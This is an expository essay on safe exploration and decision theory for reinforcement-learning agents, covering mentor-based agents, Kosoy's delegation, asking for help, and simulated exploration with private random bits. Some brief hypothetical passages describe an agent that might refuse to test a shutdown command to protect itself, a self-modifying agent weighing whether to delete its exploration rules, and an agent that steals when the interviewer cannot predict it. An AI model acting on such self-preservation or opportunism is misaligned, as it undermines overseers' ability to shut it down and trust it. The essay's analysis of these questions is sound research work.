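Both results require that the agent doesn't look further and further ahead over time, which holds if it discounts future rewards by a constant factor at each time step. The priors must also include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and must have finite entropy. Entropy is the average amount of information needed to find out which possibility is true. For example, it is 20 bits if there are about a million equally likely possibilities.

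Because the entropy is finite, the agent can expect to gain only a finite amount of information in its whole life. Suppose β did not go to zero. Then, for some m, Mentee would infinitely often expect to gain at least a fixed amount, say half a bit, from m steps of mentoring. Since β depends on that amount, the mentor would have at least a fixed chance, say 1%, of acting for all m steps each time. Each time Mentee expected such a gain would therefore add at least 0.005 bits on average, so 4,000 of these times would use up all 20 bits. The truth has a positive prior probability, so if this went on forever in the real environment, the agent's expected total gain would be infinite, which is impossible.

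Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what would happen if the mentor took over. It can also predict the results of its own policy, because it keeps observing them. Suppose the mentor's policy is worth 0.6 and Mentee's own is worth 0.5. When both estimates are within 0.01 of the truth, Mentee values the mentor's policy at 0.59 or more and its own at 0.51 or less, so it changes its behaviour. It can copy the mentor or use what it has learned to make a better plan.

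### A test on a small grid

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on 10-by-10 grids containing walls, reward dispensers and traps. The dispensers are at least five moves from the start and give a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell contains a trap with probability 0.2, and a trap gives a reward of −30 at every step forever. An agent that entered ten new cells without knowing their contents would have about an 11% chance of avoiding every trap. The mentor knows where the traps are and avoids them, but otherwise moves at random.

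Exact planning would have taken too long, so the agents looked six steps ahead and estimated the value of their options from 1,200 simulated continuations. Mentee assumed that in each cell the mentor picks each direction in some set with equal probability. There are 15 possible sets for each cell, so the mentor has 15^100 possible policies, but Mentee could learn about each cell separately.

Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, which was safe but had no preference for dispensers. Mentee let the mentor act on about one step in 15 (a fraction of 0.067 ± 0.025). It was slow to return to a dispenser after the mentor led it away, partly because its planning was approximate.

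The test shows that an approximation of Mentee can run on a computer and can benefit from a mentor that is safe but not very capable. It doesn't show that Mentee explores more cleverly than the other agents, because those agents had no mentor with knowledge of the traps. The mentor never made a fatal mistake, and the reported results come from a single random seed, although other seeds gave similar results.

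The grid hardly tests whether Mentee is safe when it chooses for itself. Mentee's prior gives each cell an equal chance of being empty or containing a wall, a dispenser or a trap. The expected reward for entering an unknown cell is therefore 0.25 × (−30) + 0.25 × 0.75, or about −7.3, on the first step alone. This gives Mentee a strong reason not to enter unknown cells on its own. A Bayes-optimal agent without a mentor would have the same reason to avoid them, but the comparison didn't include such an agent.

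### When Mentee chooses for itself

Cohen and colleagues say that Mentee's exploration is safe but the agent as a whole may not be, because it can generalise badly and destroy itself while exploiting. The two-door problem shows how this could happen. Suppose Mentee must go through one of two doors on its first step, and the mentor knows which one leads to a reward of 1 forever. On that step, only the terms with k = 0 count, and their caps add up to about 0.645, so Mentee chooses for itself with a probability of at least 35%, however much it has to learn. If it then picks a door at random, it has at least about an 18% chance of choosing the wrong one.

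Both guarantees still hold after Mentee has gone through the wrong door. It has nothing left to learn, so it stops asking the mentor, and its value equals the mentor's because the mentor couldn't do any better from there. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* therefore groups this result with asymptotic optimality, as a guarantee that holds regardless of the agent's earlier errors.

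Mentee also doesn't treat the mentor's caution as evidence of danger. Its beliefs about the mentor and the environment are independent, so it learns about the environment only from what happens after an action, not from the mentor's choice of action. Suppose Mentee believes there is a 60% chance that its shutdown command leads to the maximum reward forever, and expects 0.5 from staying on. Even if the mentor has declined to use the command 10,000 times, Mentee still values the command at 0.6 or more and will use it as soon as Mentee chooses for itself.

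A mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better than Mentee if the mentor can recognise the danger, because it interferes as little as possible with an otherwise successful agent. But they expect that in many complex environments a mentor will avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar. For example, a technician who has never mixed two chemicals may not know that the mixture explodes. The technician can explore safely for the agent, but can't be relied on to veto a plan of the agent's that involves mixing them.

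### Acting only where the advisor might act

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, restricts the agent's own choices as well as its exploration. The agent can act directly or delegate the action to an advisor, in which case it sees what the advisor does and what state follows. The advisor must meet two conditions in every state:

- it never takes an action that reduces the value attainable in the long run;
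- it takes some optimal action with a probability greater than ε.

The agent considers a finite number of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η, which plays a different role from Mentee's η. At the start of each interval, it draws one hypothesis to act on, as in Thompson sampling. Before it takes an action, it checks the action against every remaining hypothesis. If any of them implies that the advisor would never take this action in the current state, the agent delegates.

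In the two-door problem, the agent might have one hypothesis in which the left door is good and the advisor goes left, and another in which the right door is good and the advisor goes right. Neither door passes the check, so the agent delegates, and the advisor takes it through the good one. The check also prevents the agent from shutting itself down while it considers it possible that the advisor would never do so in that state. If it has learned that the advisor might shut it down when it is about to overheat, it can shut itself down in that situation.

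Cohen and colleagues describe this agent as taking an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. One such observation is enough, because it rules out every hypothesis in which the mentor never takes that action in that state. Sometimes the agent doesn't need even one, because if the remaining hypotheses differ about several states at once, watching the mentor in one state can show the agent what is safe in another.

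Kosoy proves that the agent's regret grows no faster than (1 − γ)^(−3/4) and the number of delegations no faster than (1 − γ)^(−1/4), where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9999, the agent looks about 10,000 steps ahead. Ignoring constants, it then loses at most about 1,000 steps' worth of reward and delegates at most about 10 times. If it looks 100 million steps ahead, it loses at most about a million steps' worth and delegates at most about 100 times, so the limit on its average loss falls from 10% to 1%. The number of delegations stays low for much the same reason as with Mentee. Each delegation is expected to provide at least a certain amount of information, and there is a limited amount to learn about which hypothesis in a finite set is true.

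This guarantee is stronger than Mentee's. It compares the agent with the best policy from the start, so entering a trap counts against the agent. The agent also approaches the best possible reward, even if the advisor usually performs badly. If every action is safe, an advisor that acts at random can meet both conditions. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would do no better than chance, but Kosoy's agent learns which actions are best.

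Kosoy's theorem, however, applies only to a much simpler world, with finite sets of states, actions and hypotheses. Doubling the number of hypotheses roughly triples the bound on regret. The designer must also set the agent's parameters in advance for a particular discount factor.

The advisor has to be reliable even in situations it would hardly ever reach by itself, because the agent can string together actions that the advisor rarely takes. If each action has a probability of 1%, the advisor would carry out a particular sequence of ten about once in 10^20 attempts, yet it must avoid every trap in the state where the sequence ends.

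The agent also runs a small risk of discarding the true hypothesis. With N hypotheses and a discard threshold of η, the probability that this ever happens is at most η(N − 1), which is 1% for 11 hypotheses and a threshold of 0.001. If this happens, the agent no longer checks its actions against the true hypothesis and may enter a trap.

The commenter under *Musings on Exploration* warned of hypotheses that turn manipulative at a critical moment, but thought delegation helps because the agent delegates at exactly that moment. In Kosoy's algorithm, this works if the agent still checks the true hypothesis and that hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take the manipulated action.

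### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's agent may see the same state more than once, but in many real tasks situations never repeat exactly, as with a surgeon's patients. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows infinitely many situations and assumes the agent can transfer what it learns between similar ones. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of all its payoffs is its chance of avoiding catastrophe through all T steps. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's actions.

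Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both this regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to go to zero as T grows. Getting the average regret per step to go to zero isn't enough, because a single fatal mistake in a million steps hardly affects the average.

They call their assumption about similar situations local generalisation. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and μ(x, a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action a, then

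|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

for some constant L. Suppose that the inputs are spots on X-rays, measured in millimetres, and that L is 0.1. If the agent treats a 3.1 mm spot as the mentor treated a 3 mm spot, it changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.01.

This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks on a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case regret goes to 1, meaning that it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. For example, the range from 0 to 1 might be divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a very small risk, and knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help in the others. With L = 1, the wrong action can carry an average risk of 1 in 40,000. If the agent asks only 100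 times in a million steps, it has to guess on about 990,000 of them and is wrong on about half. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 4 in a million.

The agent can do better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a sufficiently simple class. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the policies in the class can give every possible combination of answers. For the policies "operate if the spot is larger than some size", this number is 1, because no such policy operates on a small spot but not on a larger one. If the VC dimension is finite, and the inputs are random and not too concentrated in any small region, the agent can succeed by combining two rules:

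- give each policy in the class a weight, ask the mentor at random times, and reduce the weights of policies that disagree with the answer;
- draw a policy according to the weights and follow it, but ask the mentor if the input is too far from every earlier query in which the mentor took the proposed action.

The random queries keep the agent from making many mistakes, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits the harm from each one. If n numbers describe each input, then over T steps the agent's regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and its queries grow like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms. If we also ignore constants, the agent has a regret of 0.01 and makes 100,000 queries over a million steps when n is 1. When n is 10, its regret is about 0.5 and it asks on about 72% of steps. Plaut and colleagues prove the same bounds for inputs chosen by an adversary if the policy class has a finite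 Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of simplicity.

### Earning reward as well as avoiding catastrophe

An agent can avoid every catastrophe and still earn no reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the approach to Markov decision processes in which the agent must also earn reward, some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. It measures regret by comparing the total rewards of the agent and the mentor when both start from the same state. In the two-door problem, an agent that takes the wrong door when the mentor would have taken the right one has a regret of T − 1. The agent can't make this mistake on the first step, because it has no earlier queries to compare with and so asks the mentor.

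The proof splits the agent's regret into two parts. One comes from being in worse states than the mentor would have reached, and the other from taking worse actions than the mentor would have taken in the agent's own states. A mistake that leads to worse states can cost the agent at most one unit of reward on each of the T steps. The total regret is therefore at most about T times the bound for avoiding catastrophe, which is roughly T^(−1/(2n+2)) in this version. Multiplying the two gives

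regret ≈ T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

and the number of queries grows at the same rate. The average regret goes to zero, but very slowly if n is large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average loss falls to 1% after 100 million steps if n is 1, but only after 10^44 steps if n is 10. The paper suggests that giving the agent a set of examples at the start could improve this considerably, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space with queries.

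The agent doesn't use the rewards it receives and learns only what the mentor would do. The guarantee is therefore relative to the mentor's performance, which may be far from optimal, whereas Kosoy's agent and Mentee can do better than their mentors.

The method also requires the agent to measure perfectly how far the present state is from earlier ones. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must recognise every unfamiliar situation, which the paper calls a major open problem. If the risk of cancer rises sharply at exactly 3 mm, spots of 2.9 mm and 3.1 mm carry very different risks, and an agent that compares only their sizes may fail to ask the mentor. The agent must also observe the state completely and know a class of policies that includes the mentor's. The paper says that its algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

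### Why not settle for Bayes-optimality?

*Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* is a forum post by one of the paper's authors about Mentee and the theorem on destruction. Its advice is blunter: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." It recommends that a person or some other trusted entity explore for the agent. A commenter asked why the paper concluded that artificial agents need "parenting" instead of simply recommending Bayes-optimality over asymptotic optimality. The paper itself calls it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk is too high.

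The author replied that the two ideas go together, because the simplest form of parenting would help a Bayes-optimal agent. How much such an agent explores and learns depends entirely on its prior. The author thought a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, though not necessarily in the right way. If "parents" can guide the agent towards situations where it can learn without giving up so much safety, a designer might as well use them.

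Asking the mentor lets Mentee escape a dogmatic prior. Suppose Mentee is 99% sure that acting at all leads to a reward of 0 forever, and gives a 1% probability to a reward of 1. If it expects the mentor to act on the next step, it expects to learn about 0.08 bits. With η = 0.1, the one-step term alone makes β about 0.004, so Mentee hands over control at least once every 250 steps or so. Seeing the mentor act and get a reward of 1 refutes the dogma. If acting really were fatal, a trustworthy mentor would do nothing, and Mentee would gradually stop expecting to learn anything by asking.

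Cohen and colleagues compare this to raising children. For years, parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that most mistakes are recoverable, such as a broken arm rather than a broken neck. By the time they stop, the child should know enough never to mistake a fatal unknown for a harmless one. This suggests that a mentor could also choose where the agent learns, which none of these algorithms includes.

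Another commenter under the post argued that people can do well without exhaustive exploration because they know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow. The author answered that people are only "pretty sure" of this, and that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty they must still choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. When someone else asked for a useful guarantee weaker than asymptotic optimality, the author suggested only Mentee's guarantee of matching its mentor.

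An agent may not always have a mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* suggests that the agent might also learn caution from experiences that are bad but not fatal, as a person may be more careful about food after serious food poisoning. The paper doesn't model this kind of learning, which would help only with dangers that have a milder form.

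## How can an agent learn from simulated worlds in which it explored?

An agent without a mentor may still avoid exploring for itself if it can compute what would have happened had it explored. Garrabrant's proposal, from the comments on abramdemski and Garrabrant's post, is for the agent to learn about an action from a simulated world in which it took that action. Any damage then stays in the simulation.

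### One draw for a whole lifetime

Garrabrant describes the idea in a sentence or two. Written out as an algorithm, it has these steps:

- before the first decision, draw k private random bits and keep them for life;
- if all the bits are 0, which has a probability of ε = 2^(−k), explore;
- otherwise never explore, and at each decision simulate the worlds in which the bits were all 0 and the agent took each available action a;
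- take the action with the highest E[U | bits all 0, A = a].

The bits are private, meaning they affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent simulates exploring and taking the 5, which yields 5, and exploring and taking the 10, which yields 10. It therefore takes the 10, even if it has never taken a 10 before.

Suppose that an agent faces ten million decisions and earns 0.5 at each, and that a shutdown command would end all reward. With k = 20, the probability of drawing only zeros is 1 in 1,048,576. Even if exploring would lead the agent to use the shutdown command at the first opportunity, the risk that it ever shuts itself down by exploring is only about one in a million, because it draws the bits once. The risk would be the same for ten billion decisions.

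If the agent instead draws 20 new bits at every decision and shuts down whenever they are all 0, its probability of surviving all ten million decisions is about e^(−9.5), or 1 in 14,000. On average, it lasts for about a million decisions and loses 90% of its reward. With the single draw, the expected loss is at most about 5 units out of five million.

The simulations supply the trials that the agent no longer makes itself. In them, a copy of the agent still uses the shutdown command and the rewards still stop, but almost everything the agent learns this way requires only computing time.

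The size of ε also no longer affects how fast the agent learns. An agent that explores in the real world gets data only when a rare event occurs, so a smaller ε slows its learning. In simulation, it can set the bits to 0 and run the program. Using 40 bits instead of 20 lowers the lifetime risk to about one in a trillion, and the estimates are just as good.

The proposal does not specify how the exploring agent should spread its trials over its lifetime. If it shut down at its first decision, the real agent would learn nothing from the simulation about the second. One solution is to use further private bits to choose a single decision and a single action to try there, and have the exploring agent behave normally at every other decision. At decision 500, the real agent then simulates the worlds in which decision 500 was chosen. These worlds share its own world's history up to that point, so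 each trial starts from the real agent's current situation. For example, a robot helicopter two metres above the ground would learn what happens if it flies downwards from that height.

All this assumes that the simulations are accurate and that the environment doesn't itself react to what the agent does in the other worlds.

### An infinitesimal chance of exploring

The number of bits must be finite, even if every extra bit makes the agent safer without losing it any information. An infinite sequence of random bits has probability 0 of being all zeros, so computing E[U | bits all 0, A = a] would again involve dividing by zero.

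The commenter Gurkenglas proposed making ε infinitesimal, which means that it is positive but smaller than every positive real number. Events with this probability never actually happen, Gurkenglas said, and are there only to keep the agent's reasoning from dividing by 0. If the agent takes the 10 with probability ε, then

E[U | A = 10] = 10ε/ε = 10,

because the infinitesimals cancel. The expected loss from exploring is also infinitesimal. Even if the agent stands to lose five million units, 5,000,000ε is less than any ordinary gain.

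*Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* (Halpern, 2018) compares several rigorous ways to condition on events of probability 0. One uses infinitesimals. Another, the lexicographic probability system, is a ranked list of ordinary probability distributions, in which the first matters most and each later one matters much less than those before it. In the five-and-ten problem, the first distribution might assign probability 1 to taking the 5, and the second might assign probability 1 to taking the 10. An event's overall probability is roughly its probability under the first distribution plus ε times its probability under the second, so taking the 10 has probability 0 + ε × 1 = ε. To condition on taking the 10, the agent drops any distribution that gives this event probability 0 and conditions the remaining ones in the ordinary way.

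Halpern proves that ranked lists and infinitesimal probabilities are equivalent for making decisions if there are finitely many possible states of the world. For every ranked list, some assignment of infinitesimal probabilities puts all bets in the same order of preference, and vice versa. With infinitely many states, infinitesimals can represent more than ranked lists can. Game theorists use such methods to analyse how players would respond to a move that nobody expects.

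These methods always give the agent an estimate for the 10, but the estimate can be wrong. The second distribution could describe worlds in which the agent takes the 10 only because cosmic rays have damaged it, as in the example from *Embedded Agency*. To get a useful estimate, the agent has to base its second distribution on worlds where its private bits differ but its circuits still work.

Gurkenglas suggested that an agent in such a simulated world might notice that it had just made a choice of probability ε and conclude that it was in a simulation. It should carry on anyway, to help the version of itself running the simulation. An agent can conclude that it is simulated nearly as safely with 20 bits, because if every agent that doesn't explore simulates one that does, there are about a million simulated agents with 20 zeros for every real one. But an agent that wanted to protect itself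 might refuse to try the shutdown command even in a simulation, and the real agent would then learn nothing about shutdown. A designer therefore has reason to make the exploring agent follow a fixed rule.

Gurkenglas's agent chooses p, its probability of taking the 10, after looking for a proof that its utility is a particular linear function of p. Garrabrant also asked whether an agent that proves that p is 1/2 and that its utility is 7.5 has then proved that its utility is 7.5 for every p. The true function, 5 + 5p, gives 7.5 when p is 1/2, but so does 10 − 5p, which implies the agent should take the 5. The agent has only one actual value of p, and one point doesn't determine a line. It can find a second point only if it can separate itself from the rest of the world well enough to replace its own choice with a different one. The simulated worlds provide two points, since exploring and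 taking the 5 corresponds to p = 0, and exploring and taking the 10 corresponds to p = 1.

Gurkenglas answered that the agent would never prove with certainty what it was going to do. Before acting, it would always check a "ceremonial Boltzmann Bit", which is permanently set to "don't explore" but which the agent treats as having an ε chance of flipping. An agent that can rewrite its own program might notice that checking this bit has no effect. Gurkenglas expected it to leave the check in place because it would also see that its reasoning about alternatives would crash without it. A rule that never leads to a real trial doesn't carry the risk of catastrophe that *Musings on Exploration* gives as a reason for deleting exploration rules.

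### Private bits and causal decision theory

Garrabrant compared the infinitesimal to an infinite sequence of private bits, where the agent explores if every bit is 0. Giving the agent these bits and a promise that they don't change the rest of the world amounts to giving it "access to a causal counterfactual". He concluded that a designer with a true source of randomness can implement causal decision theory.

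Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an action by its effects. It treats the action as set from outside the agent, with everything except the action's effects left unchanged. Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an action by its conditional expected utility, E[U | A = a], which also reflects whatever else the action is evidence of.

The two ratings can differ even in a simple maintenance problem. Suppose a built-in reflex makes a machine call a technician whenever its motor rattles, which happens on 10% of days. Its planning program has a record of the calls but not of the rattles. A call halves the risk of a breakdown, from 60% to 30% on days with a rattle and from 4% to 2% on other days. In this record, the motor breaks down on 30% of the days with a call and only 4% of the days without one. A planner that conditions on this record will conclude that it should stop calling the technician.

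Now suppose that the planner simulates worlds in which private random bits decide whether the machine calls. A call is then no evidence of whether the motor is rattling, because the bits are independent of the motor. The risk of a breakdown is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8% with a call, and 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 4% = 9.6% without one. The difference between these risks is the effect of calling. Researchers run randomised controlled trials for the same reason, and *Musings on Exploration* notes how much such trials help in working out causes.

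Garrabrant pointed out that the agent can compare exploring and taking the 5 with exploring and taking the 10, without considering what it actually does. If it compared the simulated 10 with the 5 it usually takes, the difference could come partly from the circumstances in which it usually takes the 5. The comparison also fails if the bits that trigger exploration aren't private. If an agent took them from a temperature sensor that outputs zeros in freezing weather, all its exploring worlds would have icy roads, and driving would look more dangerous in the simulations than it is on a warm day.

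Jessica Taylor, in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, describes an oddity of CDT that private bits can avoid. In a deterministic universe, an agent whose program makes it take the 10 could take the 5 only by breaking a physical law, which might have other important consequences. If the agent's bits are truly random, they could come out as zeros and make it take the 5, which would be unlikely but would break no physical law.

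Private bits also help with an infinite loop that Taylor describes. To condition on its own action, a fully Bayesian EDT agent would have to model every possible world, each of which contains a copy of the agent doing the same, so the calculation never ends. A CDT agent can ignore the copy's output because it imagines the action as set from outside. The private-bits agent can likewise skip the copy's deliberation when it explores, because the bits determine the action then, but it still has to work out what the copy does afterwards.

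An agent that relies on private bits also shares a limitation of CDT. Garrabrant described two agents with exactly the same program that each choose between a 5 and a 10, and that both get nothing if they choose differently. He used this case to argue that Gurkenglas's proposal relied on an unstated separation between the agent and its environment. Gurkenglas replied that each agent has its own bits, so both take the 10 with probability (1 − ε)² and their expected utility is

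10(1 − ε)² + 5ε²,

which is 10 apart from an infinitesimal.

This calculation assumes that both agents already favour the 10. If both favour the 5, each simulates a world in which its own bits are all 0 and its twin acts as usual. In that world, exploring by taking the 10 yields 0 because the twins' choices don't match, while exploring by taking the 5 yields 5. Both agents therefore keep taking the 5, although each would get 10 if both took the 10. An EDT agent that knows its twin will make the same choice expects 10 from taking the 10.

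### Conditional oracles

Taylor's own solution keeps EDT, removes real exploration, and builds on reflective oracles. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer in every case. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) precisely defines a reflective oracle. A query specifies a threshold p between 0 and 1, a program that may use random bits, and the program's input so far. If the program always stops with an output of 0 or 1, the oracle answers "yes" when the probability of a 1 is above p and "no" when it is below p. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

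The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. If the probability were 0.7, the oracle would answer "yes" and the program would always output 0. If it were 0.3, the oracle would answer "no" and the program would always output 1. The only consistent probability is exactly 1/2, which results when the oracle gives each answer half the time.

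*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles for players who would otherwise reason about each other's reasoning forever. No program can fully replace a reflective oracle, but some are limit computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answers.

A reflective oracle would break the infinite loop for an EDT agent, but it wouldn't by itself ensure that the agent takes the 10. Taylor expects that the oracle could give any answer about an action the agent takes with probability 0. It would then be consistent for the agent to always take the 10 while the oracle predicts a bad outcome for the 5, or to always take the 5 while the oracle predicts a bad outcome for the 10.

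Taylor noticed that the second solution is extremely unstable. As soon as the 10 has any probability at all, the agent's conditional estimates are perfect. In her version of the problem, the agent wins if it takes the 10 and loses if it takes the 5. If it takes the 10 with a probability of one in a billion, its chance of winning given that it takes the 10 is

(1/1,000,000,000)/(1/1,000,000,000) = 1.

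She therefore defines a conditional oracle, which tells the agent whether it is more likely to win given one action or given the other. Only a finite number of programs can take part, so there are finitely many complete tables of answers the oracle could give. Taylor considers probability distributions over these tables and calls a distribution fully mixed if it gives every table some probability. The agent then has some probability of receiving either answer, and so of taking either action. To test whether a distribution D is acceptable, her definition works roughly as follows:

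- take a sequence of fully mixed distributions that get closer and closer to D;
- for each one, find answers that are accurate about a world with that distribution;
- accept D if those answers also get closer and closer to D, or if D is a mixture of limits obtained in this way.

Suppose D makes the agent always take the 5. The nearby distributions might make it take the 5 with a probability of 99%, 99.9%, and then 99.99%. In each case the chance of winning is 1 given the 10 and 0 given the 5, so the accurate answer is always that the 10 is better. These answers don't approach D, so D doesn't meet the definition. Taylor proves that every distribution that meets the definition makes the agent take the 10 with probability 1. She also proves that at least one such distribution always exists, using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a suitable map sends some point to a set containing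 that point.

The agent therefore never explores, but its choice depends on nearby worlds in which it occasionally takes the other action. Taylor compares this to trembling-hand perfect equilibrium in game theory, where players' strategies must remain sensible when each player has a tiny chance of making a wrong move by accident. In her construction, the accident is an unusual answer from the oracle rather than damage to the agent's circuits, so the estimate for the 10 doesn't include the consequences of insanity.

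When there are more than two actions, Taylor splits the agent into a chain of agents with two options each. The first agent either takes the first action or hands over to the second, which chooses between the remaining actions. She shows that the chain picks the best of three bills worth 5, 10 and 15. The method sometimes has trouble with later agents that have no incentive to choose well, according to an edit to the post, which originally said that it had no such trouble.

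The trouble can arise when one option is to stop. Suppose that the first agent can either shut everything down, for a utility of 0, or hand over to a second agent, which chooses between utilities of 1/2 and 1. In a nearby distribution, the second agent's program might pick 1 very rarely, and in 60% of those cases the first agent might already have shut everything down. The expected utility given that the program picks 1 is then only 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which is less than 1/2, so the second agent chooses 1/2.

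As the distributions approach the limit, the probability that the first agent shuts everything down goes to zero. But the 60% doesn't change, so the second agent still responds to a threat that nobody carries out. This happens because the two agents' accidents are correlated. If independent private bits decided each agent's rare choices, the second agent's choice of 1 would give no information about what the first agent had done. An oracle that can compare more than two actions at once would avoid splitting the agent in this example.

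Taylor proved that an agent with accurate answers about nearby worlds doesn't need to explore in its own, a result she called "major progress in decision theory". Her proof doesn't show how an agent could find out what an unfamiliar command does, because the oracle has access to the decision problem as a program and answers accurately from the start. Taylor left open whether the approach could work with logical inductors, which reach their estimates through experience.

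### Learning from smaller copies

*Embedded Agency* points out that an embedded agent that models its environment in every detail must also model itself in every detail, and such a model would be as big as the whole agent. This makes it hard for an agent to simulate itself exploring, but it may be able to run a smaller version of itself and learn from that.

A commenter under *Musings on Exploration* thought that logical-inductor agents already learn mainly from simulated worlds, with most of the useful exploration taking place in the lifetimes of similar but simpler agents. An agent with a brain of size 10^1000 could simulate one with a brain of size 10^999 in a five-and-ten problem and see the payoff from taking each bill. It could then choose well in a problem it will face only once.

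Suppose that 1,000 agents of increasing size each make one decision and explore with a probability of 1%. About 10 will explore and may be harmed, while the larger agents learn from the results. The commenter said that any agent might explore in a way it can't recover from, but that few will, and that it is hard to predict which.

The essay's author granted that an agent might learn from other agents faster than it first appears, but replied that this "wouldn't make it explore less". The standard rule for logical-inductor agents requires infinitely many exploration steps, regardless of how much the agent already knows. Even if an agent had watched a thousand smaller copies shut themselves down and was quite sure what the command does, the rule would still make it try the command.

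The first commenter seems to be considering many agents that each make one decision, so each agent's lifetime risk is only ε, while the reply is apparently about a single agent that keeps making decisions, so its risks add up. Smaller copies can replace real exploration for such an agent only if the designer also changes the rule, for example by adopting Garrabrant's single draw. The agent could then run its trials in the smaller copies and use the results without repeating the trials itself.

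A smaller copy may also differ from the agent in ways that change the results of its actions. With a tenth of the computing power, it might take the 10 and spend it badly, or fail at a plan that the full-sized agent could carry out. The agent would then underestimate the value of the action. A shutdown command that works on the copy might not work on an agent that also runs on other machines. The agent needs to learn from the copy how actions relate to results, and it has to judge whether that relation stays the same as agents get larger.

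## When do simulated worlds teach the agent the wrong lesson?

Garrabrant saw a weakness in his own proposal, which is that an agent that learns from worlds where its private bits came out differently has to assume that its environment doesn't learn from them too. He called this "not very embedded" in the comments on his post with abramdemski. An embedded agent shares its world with other reasoners, and if the agent can compute what it would have done, some of them may be able to as well.

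### Payoffs that cross between worlds

Suppose an agent runs a pump for a client who pays it 100 a year. Its bits aren't all 0, so it will never explore. It simulates two worlds in which its bits are all 0. In one, its copy tries the shutdown command, the pump stops, and the copy earns 0. In the other, the copy stays on and earns 100. The agent correctly concludes that it should stay on.

But the client can run the same program. She simulates the first world, sees the pump stop, buys a spare pump and deducts the cost of 30 from the agent's pay. The agent then earns 70 because of a shutdown that never happened. If the client does this only when the agent isn't exploring, neither simulated payoff includes the loss. If she does it in every world, both payoffs fall by 30, so comparing them doesn't show that the trial caused the loss.

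The client might instead pay the real agent a bonus of 30 if its copy shuts down, because this proves that the command works. The copy would then help the real agent most by shutting down, even though that earns 0 in its own world. Garrabrant concluded that if the environment can reward or punish the agent in one world for what it does in another, the agent can't decide what to do just by asking which world is best. The simulated trials can now also reduce what the real agent earns, and a smaller ε doesn't shrink that loss, because the client reacts to what the copy does, however unlikely its bits were.

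Garrabrant had already given a formal example in 2017, in which the two worlds differ in a fact that the agent observes. Each day someone tosses a fair coin. The agent sees the result, but a powerful predictor doesn't. The agent then takes a 5 or a 10. After tails, it gets only the bill. After heads, it gets the bill plus 100 times the probability, according to the predictor, that it would have taken the 5 after tails. (This leaves out a scaling factor.)

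After tails, taking the 10 earns more than taking the 5. After heads, the agent can't change what it would have done after tails, so taking the 10 again earns more. The agent learns to take the 10 every day and earns about 10. If it took the 5 after tails and the 10 after heads, it would earn 5 on half the days and 110 on the others, or 57.5 on average. Trying the 5 after tails doesn't reveal this, because the extra 100 comes only when the coin lands heads.

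An agent that hadn't yet seen the coin would want to commit to taking the 5 after tails. Garrabrant compares this to people who have no secret but act as if they might, so that they could keep one if they ever had to. He adds that poker is all about this.

### The same action, explored and chosen

A predictor can also mislead the agent without looking at other worlds. Garrabrant points out that an exploring agent may take the same action either because it expects the most utility from it or because its exploration rule selects it. These two processes may require different amounts of computing time and, more importantly, one may be easier to predict than the other.

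*Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code. Suppose the job pays 100 and stealing adds 20. If the agent steals only when it explores, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may not see any point in punishing a one-off. The agent gets the job and finds that it earns 120 when it steals and 100 when it doesn't. But if it then decides to steal routinely, the interviewer will see that it is untrustworthy and reject it, and it will earn nothing.

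Garrabrant's mathematical version resembles Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box alone, leaving a smaller sum beside it. Garrabrant's agent takes a 5 or a 10, and its utility is

U = (A + 100 × P(A = 5))/1000,

where P(A = 5) is the probability that the agent's own logical inductor gives to "A = 5" that day. If the agent explores on one day in a thousand, its utility depends on its habit as follows:

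| The agent's habit | P(A = 5) | Utility from the 5 | Utility from the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always takes the 5 | 0.999 | 0.1049 | 0.1099 |
| Almost always takes the 10 | 0.001 | 0.0051 | 0.0101 |

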